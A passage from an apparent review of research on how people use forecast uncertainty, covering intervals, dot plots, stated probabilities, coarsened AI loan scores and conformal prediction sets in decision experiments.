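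This range happens to suit the costs in Joslyn's version of the game. If errors follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of outcomes lie below the range's lower end, which is almost the break-even chance of 16.7 percent. A player could therefore nearly follow the best policy by salting whenever the lower end was at or below freezing. For a forecast of 35 ± 3.6°F, the lower end is 31.4°F, so the player should salt.

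A 90 percent interval would mislead players who used it in the same way. Only 5 percent of outcomes lie below its lower end, and the chance of freezing in the game was always at least 10 percent, so the interval would have crossed the freezing point every night.

*A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty* (2009) tested intervals in a different task. Students chose which of several statements about the temperature was most likely to come true, and earned a little cash if it did. They were more likely to choose the most probable one when the forecast included 50 and 90 percent intervals, whatever subject they studied. This shows that intervals helped them compare probabilities, but no mistake in the task was worse than another. *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* (2015), however, found that uncertainty information did harm in some cases, and that people responded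 faster when it came in a graph than in a table.

### Why people ignored good advice

The advice in the first experiment came from a "Decision Support Aid" that applied the 17 percent rule. A student who followed the advice every night would have made the best possible decisions without understanding probability or working out a cut-off. But students who received the advice did not do significantly better than students who saw only the temperature.

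The students had reason to think the advice was poor. The advice was to salt on 42 of the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, and on 25 of those 42 nights the temperature stayed above freezing. A correct rule will produce many false alarms when a missed freeze costs six times as much as salting. But to a student watching the budget, following the advice seemed mostly to waste money. On average, students followed it for only three nights before departing from it.

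In the second experiment, explaining the advice did not significantly lower costs or raise trust. Some students read how the 17 percent rule follows from the costs, while others read that the advice would pay off in the long run even though it would often seem wrong. When the chance of freezing was between 10 and 23 percent, plain advice did reduce mistakes, from 41 percent with the temperature alone to about 35 percent, but mistakes cost least on those nights.

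LeClerc suggests that people resist advice based on someone else's tolerance for risk and prefer information they can use in their own way. False alarms are a simpler explanation, and *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) examined their role. LeClerc's dissertation describes a version with 388 students and a penalty of $5,000, which moves the break-even chance to 20 percent. For some students, the aid recommended salting only when the chance of freezing was 30 percent or more. This reduced false alarms only from 64 to 60 percent of its recommendations to salt, and students' decisions cost an average of $1,033 a night, compared with $1,050 for the correct cut-off. When the aid kept the correct cut-off and also showed the chance of freezing, the average fell to $991. These students also followed the advice more often, perhaps because a night that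 stays above freezing doesn't make a "25 percent chance" look wrong.

The third experiment combined advice with the chance of freezing, and the combination clearly beat the temperature alone. LeClerc concludes that the combination worked best of all, but the experiment had no group that saw only the probability, so it can't show what the advice added. In an earlier conference summary, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) report that the combination did not improve on uncertainty estimates alone.

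Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, compared all four displays directly, once with 421 students and once with 828 online workers. The game had 60 nights, the original costs and the more accurate type of forecast. The table gives the expected cost per night:

| | Students | Online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature alone | $1,100 | $1,053 |
| With advice | $1,096 | $1,032 |
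| With the chance of freezing | $1,051 | $1,020 |
| With both | $1,021 | $1,012 |
| Salting every night | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In both samples, people shown the chance of freezing did significantly better than those shown only the temperature. Adding advice to the probability saved another $30 a night among students and $8 among online workers, but Grounds does not report either difference as significant. People who saw the probability without advice often left the roads untreated when the chance of freezing was just above the break-even point. Those who also saw the advice made this mistake less often. Showing both may therefore be useful where the main concern is missing a borderline danger.

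In Joslyn and Grounds's *The use of uncertainty forecasts in complex decision tasks* (2015), people again did better overall with uncertainty estimates, even when the game offered three options or the forecasts were well below freezing. But they made worse decisions when forecasts were unexpectedly colder, and specific advice helped in that situation. People who have settled into a routine may need a clear instruction when conditions change.

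### Pay, practice and known costs

People may use uncertainty information only when they have a reason to make the effort. Before the two experiments in the table, Grounds ran the game with 261 online workers who received a flat $1 however well they played. Showing them the chance of freezing did not significantly improve their decisions, although it did raise their trust in the forecasts. Decisions did improve with it in the later experiments, which paid a bonus for good results. Grounds suggests that the bonus made the difference, but didn't randomly assign people to receive one, so other differences between the experiments could explain the improvement. Trust is still an unreliable way to judge a display, because people can trust a forecast more without using it better.

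The bonuses also show how hard the game was. Players earned a bonus only if they finished with more than $12,000, the amount they would have had left after salting every night. Only 131 of the 421 students and 389 of the 828 online workers earned one.

Participants in these experiments had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew exactly what each mistake cost, and they learned the result of every decision within seconds, over 60 to 120 similar nights. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an accepted applicant repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Participants could also rely on the probabilities, because the researchers had matched them to the outcomes, so the experiments don't show whether people would notice intervals that were too narrow.

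The results extend beyond students. The online workers in Grounds's last experiment were 35 years old on average, although 57 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, a higher share than in the US population. People who were better with numbers generally made better decisions, sometimes even without a stated probability. Grounds found no group that the probabilities seriously harmed.

A more recent study from Joslyn's group supports the main finding using a different decision. Han (2022), in *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, preregistered an experiment in which online workers advised schools whether to close for snow. They lost 2 points for closing and 8 points for staying open if at least six inches fell, so closing was the better choice when the chance of that much snow was above 25 percent. Some participants could also delay opening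 by an hour. The analysis covers 178 people, who saw either a predicted snow depth alone or the depth with probabilities.

Participants who saw the probabilities lost about 7 points more than the best policy over 61 decisions, compared with 12 points for those who saw only the depth. Seeing the probabilities helped about as much with two options as with three. The participants also did better against fixed rules than the road-salting players had. With two options, their expected loss averaged 72 points, compared with 63 for the best policy, about 80 for never closing and 122 for always closing.

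The probabilities did not significantly change how long people took to decide. People took about a second longer when they had the option to delay, and they made more overcautious mistakes than risky ones. When there were only two options, their mistake had mostly been to keep schools open when they should have closed them.

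## How people read an interval that crosses the threshold

Hardly any of the road-salting students described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. People who skip that arithmetic need a simpler rule, and with an interval they can take the cautious action whenever it crosses the threshold. A reviewer who mainly fears false accepts would then reject every item whose interval crosses the threshold. This rule is quick to apply, but how cautious it makes the reviewer depends on the probability the designer chose for the interval.

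### What the choice of interval implies

The earlier example matched a 50 percent interval to a cost ratio of 3 to 1. The same reasoning works for any central interval, meaning one with equal probability beyond each end. If the interval contains the true score with probability L, each tail holds (1 − L)/2. The whole interval is above the threshold only if less than (1 − L)/2 of the probability lies below the threshold. The probability q that the true score is above the threshold must then be greater than

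1 − (1 − L)/2 = (1 + L)/2.

Someone who follows the shortcut accepts an item only when q clears this bar. The decision rule given earlier puts the bar at C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR), so the shortcut gives the right answer when

C_FA / C_FR = (1 + L) / (1 − L).

Take the precise score of 52 from that example, with a standard deviation of 2 and an 84 percent chance of being above 50.

| Interval | Range | Shortcut's result | Chance needed to accept | Implied cost of a false accept against a false reject |
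| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 50.7 to 53.3 | accept | 75 percent | 3 to 1 |
| 80 percent | 49.4 to 54.6 | reject | 90 percent | 9 to 1 |
| 90 percent | 48.7 to 55.3 | reject | 95 percent | 19 to 1 |
| 95 percent | 48.1 to 55.9 | reject | 97.5 percent | 39 to 1 |

The reviewer accepts the item when shown the first interval and rejects it when shown any of the other three, although all four describe the same prediction. By choosing which interval to show, the designer has in effect decided how much worse a false accept is than a false reject. A 95 percent interval, which many designers would choose out of habit, sets that ratio at 39 to 1, which few would choose on purpose.

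A designer who knows how bad each kind of mistake is can choose the interval to match. If accepting requires a probability of t, the interval's level L should be 2t − 1, so a t of 0.8 needs a 60 percent interval. If both mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5 and L is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Any visible interval then makes people who use the shortcut too cautious.

Reviewers who use the shortcut reject more items when the system is less accurate. With a standard deviation of 2, a score must be at least 51.3 for a 50 percent interval to clear the threshold, and 53.9 for a 95 percent interval. With a standard deviation of 10, the figures are 56.7 and 69.6. A reviewer who sees 95 percent intervals from the less accurate system, and receives only scores between 40 and 60, would reject every item.

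These calculations assume that the interval's actual coverage matches its label. If intervals labelled 95 percent contain the true score only 88 percent of the time, and the misses split evenly between the two sides, the probability the shortcut requires drops from 97.5 to 94 percent and the implied cost ratio from 39 to about 16. The formula also fails for an interval with unequal tails. Some software shows the shortest interval with the stated probability, which usually has unequal tails when errors are skewed.

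Crossing is a better test of whether to refer a case. Suppose each kind of mistake carries a loss of 1, and a check carries a loss of c and always reveals the true score. Under the earlier rule, the user should refer a case when the probability on each side of the threshold is above c. A central interval with level L crosses the threshold when the probability on each side is more than (1 − L)/2, so the two conditions match if L = 1 − 2c. If c is 0.3, the designer can show a 40 percent interval and tell users to refer every case whose interval crosses the threshold. With a 95 percent interval, that instruction would make sense only if c were 0.025, a fortieth of the loss from a mistake.

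### Simulated power shut-offs

Electric utilities sometimes cut the power in high winds so that trees falling on live lines don't start wildfires. Researchers have turned this decision into an online task for non-experts. Participants see a chart of the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour. They should cut the power if they think the wind is too likely to exceed 50 miles per hour.

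Turning the circuit off is the cautious action here, so the upper end of the interval matters. It is above 50 when the chance of wind above 50 is greater than (1 − L)/2, which is 25 percent for a 50 percent interval and 2.5 percent for a 95 percent interval.

*Decisions in the Balance* (Matzen, Stites and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with this task. The first compared 15 ways of drawing the uncertainty and five ways of putting it into words. The next two let participants choose which pictures to look at or combine several of them. Different pictures of the same forecasts led to very different decisions. Decisions depended most on how wide the uncertainty looked and whether any part of it crossed the threshold, even when participants could look at several pictures. The professional grid operators in the fourth experiment made more cautious decisions overall, but the same visual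 cues influenced them.

Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, add that in earlier studies with this task, people made more cautious decisions with 95 percent intervals than with 50 percent intervals. People using the shortcut would do this, but so would people who find wide intervals alarming, since a 95 percent interval is nearly three times as wide as a 50 percent interval for the same bell curve.

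A similar difference appeared when people rated a risk rather than made a decision. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) asked Californians to rate the danger from the virus on a 7-point scale before and after seeing a chart of deaths. The average rating rose from 4.00 to 4.09 among people who saw a forecast with a 95 percent interval and fell from 3.97 to 3.94 among those who saw a 50 percent interval. The difference is tiny, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the data.

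Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments with 923 people. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct decision. Turning the circuit off always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind went above 50 cost 10 cents. Compared with the correct decision, an unnecessary shut-off therefore left a participant 7 cents worse off (−2 instead of 5), and a missed shut-off left them 13 cents worse off (−10 instead of 3). By the decision rule, the break-even probability was 7 / (7 + 13), or 35 percent.

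All the charts showed 50 percent intervals. In the first experiment, some charts also had a caption saying the forecasters had low or high confidence in the forecast. The table gives the average payment for each choice and the effect of the "low confidence" caption compared with no caption.

| Chance of wind above 50 | Turn off | Leave on | Effect of "low confidence" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | −1.75 cents | 4.25 cents | no clear change |
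| 25 percent | −0.75 cents | 1.25 cents | more shut-offs |
| 50 percent | 0.50 cents | −2.50 cents | fewer shut-offs |
| 75 percent | 1.75 cents | −6.25 cents | fewer shut-offs |
| 95 percent | 2.75 cents | −9.25 cents | no clear change |

Wherever the caption had a clear effect, it made people less likely to choose the option that paid better. The outcomes followed the chances in the first column regardless of the caption, so the best policy was to ignore it.

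Participants could not know that, and some of their reaction was reasonable. If low confidence means that the true spread is wider than the chart shows, the chance of crossing moves closer to 50 percent. A forecast with a 25 percent chance would reach the break-even point if the real standard deviation were 1.75 times as large. But a wider spread leaves a 50 percent chance unchanged and can't bring a 75 percent chance below 50, so it gives no reason to leave the circuit on in those cases. Fygenson and colleagues think the caption made participants less sure what the forecast called for, and suggest that designers can use such captions to "temper readers' decisions", but near this threshold the caption made decisions worse.

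The experiment also shows that an interval can easily look good only because it suits the costs. The 50 percent interval just touched the 50-mile line when the chance of too much wind was 25 percent, and was clearly over it when the chance was 50 percent. People who turned the circuit off only when the interval went over the line would have made the best choice on every chart. With 95 percent intervals, the same people would also have turned it off when the chance was 5 or 25 percent. Compared with leaving it on, they would have lost 6 cents each time at 5 percent and 2 cents each time at 25 percent.

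Fygenson and colleagues note that earlier research found 50 percent intervals best for this task, but that result depends on the payments. A 30 percent interval exactly matches a 35 percent break-even point. A 95 percent interval would match the break-even point if missing a dangerous wind were 39 times as bad as an unnecessary shut-off. Grid operators may have been more cautious than the other participants because they know that a real wildfire costs far more than the 13 cents it cost in the study.

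People may also decide from one end of the range if looking further takes effort. In Matzen, Stites and colleagues' *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making* (2024), 192 people started with a single forecast line and could add up to 19 more. When extra lines were free, people typically looked at five or six, and which line came first made little difference. When each extra line cost a cent, they often decided from the first one alone, and they did worse if that line was the highest or lowest of the set. A hurried reviewer might likewise decide from one end of an interval, although the study did not test intervals.

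### Mistaking the ends for things that will happen

People who use the shortcut at least read the interval as uncertainty about a single value. Some people instead read it as a range of values that will actually occur. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the deterministic construal error.

Researchers discovered by accident that people can mistake a prediction interval for the rise and fall of the temperature over the day. In their experiment, published in 2013, participants saw forecasts of the daytime high and the nighttime low, each with a bracket marking an 80 percent prediction interval. A prominent key explained every number. When asked for the most likely daytime high, which was in the middle of the bracket, some participants gave the number at the top. For the nighttime low, they gave the number at the bottom. In all, 36 percent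 of participants misread the bracket this way.

Joslyn and Savelli tried to prevent this mistake by changing the display. They used broken lines, then a bar with blurred ends. They turned the bracket around, moved the key inside the forecast and drew a separate line for the daily rise and fall. They also replaced the bracket with a single temperature and a ±, so that people would have to add or subtract to misread it. People kept making the mistake with all of these displays. It almost disappeared only when they removed the picture and described the interval in words, after which 94 percent of people identified the high and low correctly.

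The failure of the ± version suggests that people could also misread "52 ± 5". A wine inspector might think that bottles of the same wine range from 47 to 57, and a loan officer might think that the applicant's score moves between those values over the year. This mistake could be rarer with scores than with temperatures, because people are used to seeing daily highs and lows on weather websites and have no similar habit with scores. But Joslyn and Savelli suspect that it can happen in any field, because imagining one outcome is easier than imagining many. They also describe a study in which a third of professional forecasters made a similar mistake, reading a map of the chance of rain as a map of how much rain would fall.

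The effect on decisions is less clear. Joslyn and Savelli write that the mistake harmed people's decisions about heat and freeze warnings. But they also report that people who saw the bracket decided about as well overall as people who read the same interval in words, and that intervals led to better decisions than a temperature alone. One possible explanation is that the mistake can lead to the same decisions as the shortcut. Someone who mistakes the lower end for the nighttime low will issue a freeze warning whenever that end is below freezing. With an 80 percent interval, this means warning when the chance of freezing is above 10 percent, which is sensible if a missed freeze is about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

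The same experiment produced a more encouraging result. When asked for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them, people who had seen only a single temperature gave a wider range than those who had seen the interval. People already expect forecasts to be wrong, so an interval can correct their idea of how wrong a forecast may be. They may not expect the same of a credit score or a wine score.

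### Judging the values inside the interval

To estimate the chance that the true score is above the threshold, a user has to judge how likely different values inside the interval are. Joslyn and Savelli describe conflicting results on how people do this. In a 2015 study by Tak and colleagues, most people assumed values near the middle were more likely, as on a bell curve, but people who were worse with numbers assumed a flatter shape. Other studies found that people in general treat the values as about equally likely.

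For the score of 52 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95 percent interval runs from 48.1 to 55.9. Someone who thinks every value in it is equally likely would put the chance of being above 50 at about 75 percent, since about three quarters of the interval is above 50. The correct figure is 84 percent. If a false accept is four times as bad as a false reject, accepting is the better choice only when the chance is above 80 percent, so this person would wrongly reject the item.

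A narrower interval can cause the opposite mistake. For a score of 51 with the same standard deviation, the 50 percent interval runs from 49.7 to 52.3. About 87 percent of its length is above the threshold, but the chance that the true score is above 50 is only 69 percent, because half of the probability lies outside the interval. The same person would wrongly accept the item. Telling users that the middle values are more likely would help with the wide interval, but with the narrow one they also need to remember how much of the probability lies outside it.

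A more serious mistake is to confuse uncertainty about an average with the spread of individual outcomes. In the earlier example of 100 past items, a user who applied the shortcut to the 95 percent confidence interval would accept the next item, believing it had at least a 97.5 percent chance of being above the threshold, when the actual chance is about 63 percent.

The evidence on how often non-experts make this mistake is indirect. Jessica Hullman, who studies how people read uncertainty, writes in Scientific American that people, including scientists, often misunderstand error bars. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which researchers and physicians misunderstood how the error bars of 95 percent confidence intervals relate to statistical significance. That is a different mistake, but if specialists make it, a designer can't expect a reviewer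 to work out which quantity an unlabelled ± describes.

### Dots instead of a bar

A quantile dot plot replaces the interval with a pile of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each represents 5 percent. Three dots lie below 50 for the precise score of 52, which has a standard deviation of 2, and eight lie below 50 for the rough score of 52, which has a standard deviation of 10.

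People can decide by counting the dots below the threshold. The user should accept an item when there are fewer than five if a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, or fewer than ten if the two mistakes are equally bad. The same dots work in both cases, whereas the shortcut works with a given interval at only one ratio of harm between the two mistakes.

The best evidence for dot plots comes from *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), in which online participants decided when to go to the bus stop. They saw a predicted arrival time, either alone or with one of several displays of its uncertainty. They earned more if they spent less time waiting, but could miss the bus if they went too late. After each decision, the screen showed when the bus came.

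With plots of 50 dots, people's choices averaged 97 percent of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than with the arrival time alone. Their choices also became more consistent. Cumulative plots, which show the chance that the bus comes by each time, worked almost as well, although earlier researchers had thought them too hard for the public. Both kinds of plot did better than intervals, text and ordinary probability curves, by about 1 to 5 points.

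How well people did with text depended on the probability in it. A typical message said that the bus had a "very good chance" (about 85 percent) of arriving seven minutes from now or later. This is more useful to a rider willing to take a 15 percent risk of missing the bus than to one who can accept only 5 percent. Text that states a single probability has the same weakness as an interval, because the designer has chosen the risk in advance.

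The bus task differs from reviewing borderline cases in two ways. Riders chose a time, so they needed to know the chance of missing the bus at many times. A picture of the whole distribution suits that choice, but a reviewer with a fixed threshold needs only one probability. Riders also got feedback after every trip, which many reviewers don't get, and their decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 points during the study.

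Smaller studies suggest why dot plots might help. In *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016), the variance of people's probability estimates was about 1.15 times lower with dot plots than with probability curves, a modest gain. In *Examining Effort in 1D Uncertainty Communication Using Individual Differences in Working Memory* (Castro, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2021), dot plots and probability curves took less mental effort than intervals, text or plots of the average, even though they show more detail.

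Dots may also help people combine a prediction with other information. Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2018 study by Greis and colleagues in which people had to reconcile conflicting sensor readings. Those who saw only point readings tended to take a simple average. Those who saw the uncertainty gave more weight to the reliable sensors, and did this better with dot plots or probability curves than with intervals. A reviewer who judges an item to be worth 46 when the system scores it 52 similarly has to reconcile two conflicting estimates.

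*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested 95 percent intervals, probability curves, dot plots and animations of possible outcomes, each with and without the average marked. Marking the average could draw attention away from the spread, but it biased people's answers only slightly. Removing the 52 from "52 ± 5" would therefore probably not help much, and users would lose the number they need most when both mistakes are equally bad.

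### When people can count the risk but use the wrong cut-off

A dot plot doesn't show how much risk to accept. Padilla, Powell and colleagues tested this by adapting the road-salting game to alpacas in Peru. On each of 48 nights, 90 online participants saw a dot plot of the forecast low and decided whether to send the alpacas blankets. The costs were the same as in the salting game, so the break-even chance of freezing was again about 16.7 percent, and the best policy was to send blankets when at least four of the 20 dots were at or below 32°F.

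Participants could find the right answer by counting, but on the first 12 nights they took too much risk, sending blankets only when the forecast was colder than the best policy required. The pay may have encouraged this, because someone who sent blankets every night would have finished with no bonus. The road-salting students made the same kind of mistake when they saw a percentage.

On the other 36 nights, each forecast came with a statement that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in it. People became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and with "low confidence" they were more cautious than the best policy. Padilla, Powell and colleagues recommend adding such statements whenever possible. But people were more cautious even with "high confidence" than with no statement, which is odd if they were responding to its meaning. The nights without a statement always came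 first, so practice or a change of strategy could explain part of the difference. About half of the participants hardly changed their decisions.

These results seem to conflict with the power shut-off experiments, where "low confidence" led to fewer shut-offs when the danger was high. The conflict may come from the statistical model that Padilla, Powell and colleagues used. In that model, a statement moves decisions in the same direction at every temperature, so the analysis could not have shown a label making people more cautious about small risks and less cautious about large ones.

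A second experiment varied the spread of the dots. The best policy was to send blankets at forecasts below about 33°F when the standard deviation was 1 degree, and below about 35°F when it was 3 degrees. Participants became more cautious as the spread grew, as a display of uncertainty should lead them to do. People who see only a point prediction can't make this adjustment from one case to the next.

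### A plain probability

For a fixed threshold, the simplest alternative is to state the chance of being above it. The road-salting players made better decisions with that probability than with a temperature alone. Comparisons with graphs of the same uncertainty are less decisive. Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2019 experiment by Mulder and colleagues in which people made shipping decisions that depended on the thickness of sea ice. Some read a statement such as "30% chance of ice >1 m thick", and others saw box plots, fan-shaped plots or bundles of possible lines. Decisions did not differ consistently between the formats, although the bundles of lines made the ice thickness seem more uncertain.

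People can act differently when they see the same probability as a picture instead of a number. In Matzen, Howell and colleagues' *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (2023), 98 people decided whether to evacuate a cabin threatened by a wildfire. The payments were the same as in Fygenson and colleagues' experiments, so the best policy was to stay when the risk was 30 percent or less and leave when it was 40 percent or more. Participants saw the risk as a number, such as "a 60 in 100 chance", or as a grid with 60 of 100 icons coloured in.

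People evacuated more often when they saw the icon grid. Using burning houses as icons, or scattering the coloured icons at random, could increase the difference. Of the 98 participants, 94 changed how much risk they required before leaving depending on the display, and only one followed the best policy with every display. The extra caution helped when the risk was 40 percent or more and hurt when it was 30 percent or less.

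Pictures don't always make people more cautious, however. In an earlier evacuation study by Cheong and colleagues, which Matzen, Howell and colleagues discuss, people evacuated more often, and decided correctly more often, with numbers than with maps. But under time pressure, they did significantly worse with numbers than with maps. A reviewer with a long queue might therefore do better with a picture than a test without time pressure would suggest.

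## Alternatives to an interval

Instead of an interval, a designer can show the same uncertainty as a dot plot or a stated probability, or give the user explicit advice on what to do about it. The designer can also simplify the score, list the answers that remain plausible, send unclear cases to someone else, or train the users.

### Reducing a score to two categories

A designer can hide a model's score and show only whether it is above or below a cutoff. This is called coarsening, because many different scores look the same. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this with 149 US loan specialists. The specialists had 12 years of experience on average, so the results may not apply to non-experts.

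The specialists reviewed real applications from Home Credit, a lender whose records show whether each applicant repaid on time. They saw facts such as the applicant's income, age, time in the current job and credit scores, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision to approve or deny. An AI model trained on the lender's records estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. Each specialist made ten decisions with no AI, ten with the full estimate, and ten with each of three messages that showed only whether the estimate was above or below 30, 50 or 70 percent.

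Slightly raising the line between "yes" and "no" has two effects. Applicants just above the old line now get a "no" instead of a "yes", so specialists who follow the message deny them. The strength of these messages also changes, because "above 70" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50" and "below 70" is a weaker warning than "below 50". Some specialists will therefore start or stop following the messages.

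Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the second effect is small if few specialists are on the verge of changing whether they follow the message. If the cases in which they follow it are also typical of all cases, the best line is close to the probability at which someone who knew only the AI's estimate would be indifferent, which is the threshold from the decision rule given earlier. The bonus made both kinds of mistake equally costly, so in theory the best line is 50 percent.

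| | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full estimate | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |
| Approving everyone | 66% |
| Always following the AI at 50 | 82% |

The message with its line at 50 beat every other display. It was 4 points better than the full estimate and 6 points better than no AI, while the full estimate was not significantly better than no AI. Moving the line to 30 or 70 removed most or all of the benefit, so a designer who simplifies a score but puts the line in the wrong place may gain nothing. When specialists could choose their own line, many put it above 50.

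Specialists also worked faster with the message at 50, taking 42.6 seconds per application, about 3 seconds less than with the full estimate. The wine inspectors lost roughly as much time when each contribution had a ±. Decisions without AI seemed to take even longer than those with the full estimate, but the times varied too much for a firm comparison.

When asked at the end which kind of help they would want, 69 specialists chose the full estimate, 45 chose a two-category message, and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose the message would give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it, and those who chose the full estimate would give up 2.5 cents. Both groups offered far more than the help was worth. The message led to six more correct decisions in every 100, worth 0.6 cents per case, and the full estimate led to two more, worth 0.2 cents. Willingness to pay shows that people like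 a display, but here it was a poor guide to how much the display helped them.

### Why less information can help

Hiding information can't help someone who uses it perfectly, but it can help someone who gives the AI too little weight.

Suppose a specialist reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 40 percent. She then averages this with the AI's estimate, giving her own figure 70 percent of the weight. If the AI's estimate is 55 percent, she arrives at 44.5 percent and denies the loan. She will approve only if the AI's estimate is at least 73 percent. But the AI has already used everything in the application, so she should approve whenever its estimate is above 50 percent.

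Now suppose she sees only "above 50" and knows that such applicants repay 80 percent of the time on average. Her combined figure is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80, or 52 percent, so she approves. The message makes the applicant at 55 look as good as the average applicant above 50, which is enough to correct her mistake.

The same message can also do harm. If her own figure is 30 percent, "above 50" brings her only to 45 percent, and she denies the loan even if the hidden estimate was 98 percent, which would have led her to approve it had she seen it. Whether the message helps overall depends on how many cases fall into each group.

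In the experiment, the gains were larger than the losses. The specialists did give their own impressions too much weight, and the message mainly led them to approve good applicants they would otherwise have denied. This happened most when their own estimate was between 34 and 66 percent. Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but with it men's accuracy rose by 9.5 points and women's by only 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from their model that choosing a line for each specialist based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points.

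As in the wine experiment, users had no information that the AI lacked, which favours any display that makes them follow the AI more. Dreyfuss and Hoong acknowledge that the specialists lacked such information, and say they are running experiments in which people have it. They also report an opposite result from Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), who had online participants check facts and found that coarsening was no better than showing the AI's full estimate. That study is closer to a non-expert reviewer's situation.

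### What a simple message hides

Even a user who weighs the evidence well can make more mistakes when shown only "above 50" instead of the full estimate. Suppose half of the applicants above the 50 percent line have a 55 percent chance of repaying and half have a 90 percent chance. The specialist also phones each employer, and hears something worrying about 20 percent of those who will repay and 60 percent of those who won't. After a worrying call, the chances of repaying fall to 29 and 75 percent. With the full estimate, the specialist should then deny the first group and approve the second, and will be wrong about 27 percent of the applicants with worrying calls. With only "above 50", the specialist can estimate only a 47 percent chance for each of these applicants, so should deny them all and will be wrong about 47 percent of them.

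The line also sets how much weight one mistake gets relative to the other, just as the choice of a 50 or 95 percent interval does for people who use the shortcut. A bank that becomes more cautious can reinterpret a full estimate, but if it receives only messages, it needs new ones.

The message helps little in borderline cases. If an applicant has probability p of repaying, changing a denial to an approval raises the chance of being right from 1 − p to p. The gain is 40 percentage points for an applicant with a 70 percent chance of repaying, but only 4 points for one at 52 percent. Most of the benefit must therefore come from applicants some way above the threshold. The user also can no longer see which cases are close to the threshold and might deserve a check.

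### How conformal prediction works

A designer can instead show every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction chooses these answers so that the list contains the right one with a stated probability, on average. It works with any model, even if the model's own probabilities are unreliable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which uses past cases held out from the model's training.

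Suppose a model labels photos as cat, dog or fox, and the designer wants 80 percent coverage.

1. Take nine past photos with known labels, and record the probability the model gave to the correct label of each. Suppose these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20.
2. Subtract each from 1 to get a misfit score: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80.
3. Multiply the number of photos plus one by the coverage: 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest misfit, 0.60, is the cut-off.
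4. For a new photo, list every label with a misfit of 0.60 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.40.

If the model gives a new photo 0.48 for cat, 0.42 for dog and 0.10 for fox, the set is "cat or dog". If it gives 0.90 for cat, the set is just "cat". The method works because the new photo's misfit is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten photos, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being at or below the cut-off.

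The same procedure can produce an interval around a score. The misfit is then the distance between the predicted and true scores. If the eighth-smallest of nine past misfits is 6, the designer can show a predicted score of 52 as 52 ± 6. This addresses Chatfield's complaint that intervals are usually too narrow, as long as new cases resemble the past ones.

As with other intervals, the promised coverage is only an average over cases, so a designer whose reviewers see only scores from 40 to 60 should calibrate on past cases in that range. Hullman and colleagues stress that the coverage is also an average over possible samples of past cases, and doesn't apply to the particular set on the screen.

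A set also doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so someone who sees "cat or dog" needs another way to choose between them. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) examines choosing the action whose worst case among the listed outcomes is least bad. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead looks for the action with the lowest expected loss. It derives its rules for ideal sets, which have the right coverage for every case, then applies them to ordinary sets, which have it only on average. Both papers are theoretical, and a busy reviewer is unlikely to do either calculation.

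### Tests of prediction sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 600 people recruited online, run by a different team from the census experiment. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw either the model's top answer with its percentage, its top ten answers with percentages, or a set of labels with 95 percent coverage. Four of the images were ordinary. The other 12 were heavily distorted by effects such as blur, snow or frost, which the model had not been trained to handle.

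| Share of correct labels | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Hard distorted images, about 30 labels in the set | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard distorted images, about 91 labels in the set | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On ordinary images, sets offered little or no advantage over the other displays, and large sets could lower accuracy. On distorted images that were still easy for the model, people were correct 80 percent of the time with sets and 90 percent with the top answer alone. People did better with sets than with the other AI displays on distorted images that were hard for the model, but for the images with the largest sets, they did just as well with no AI.

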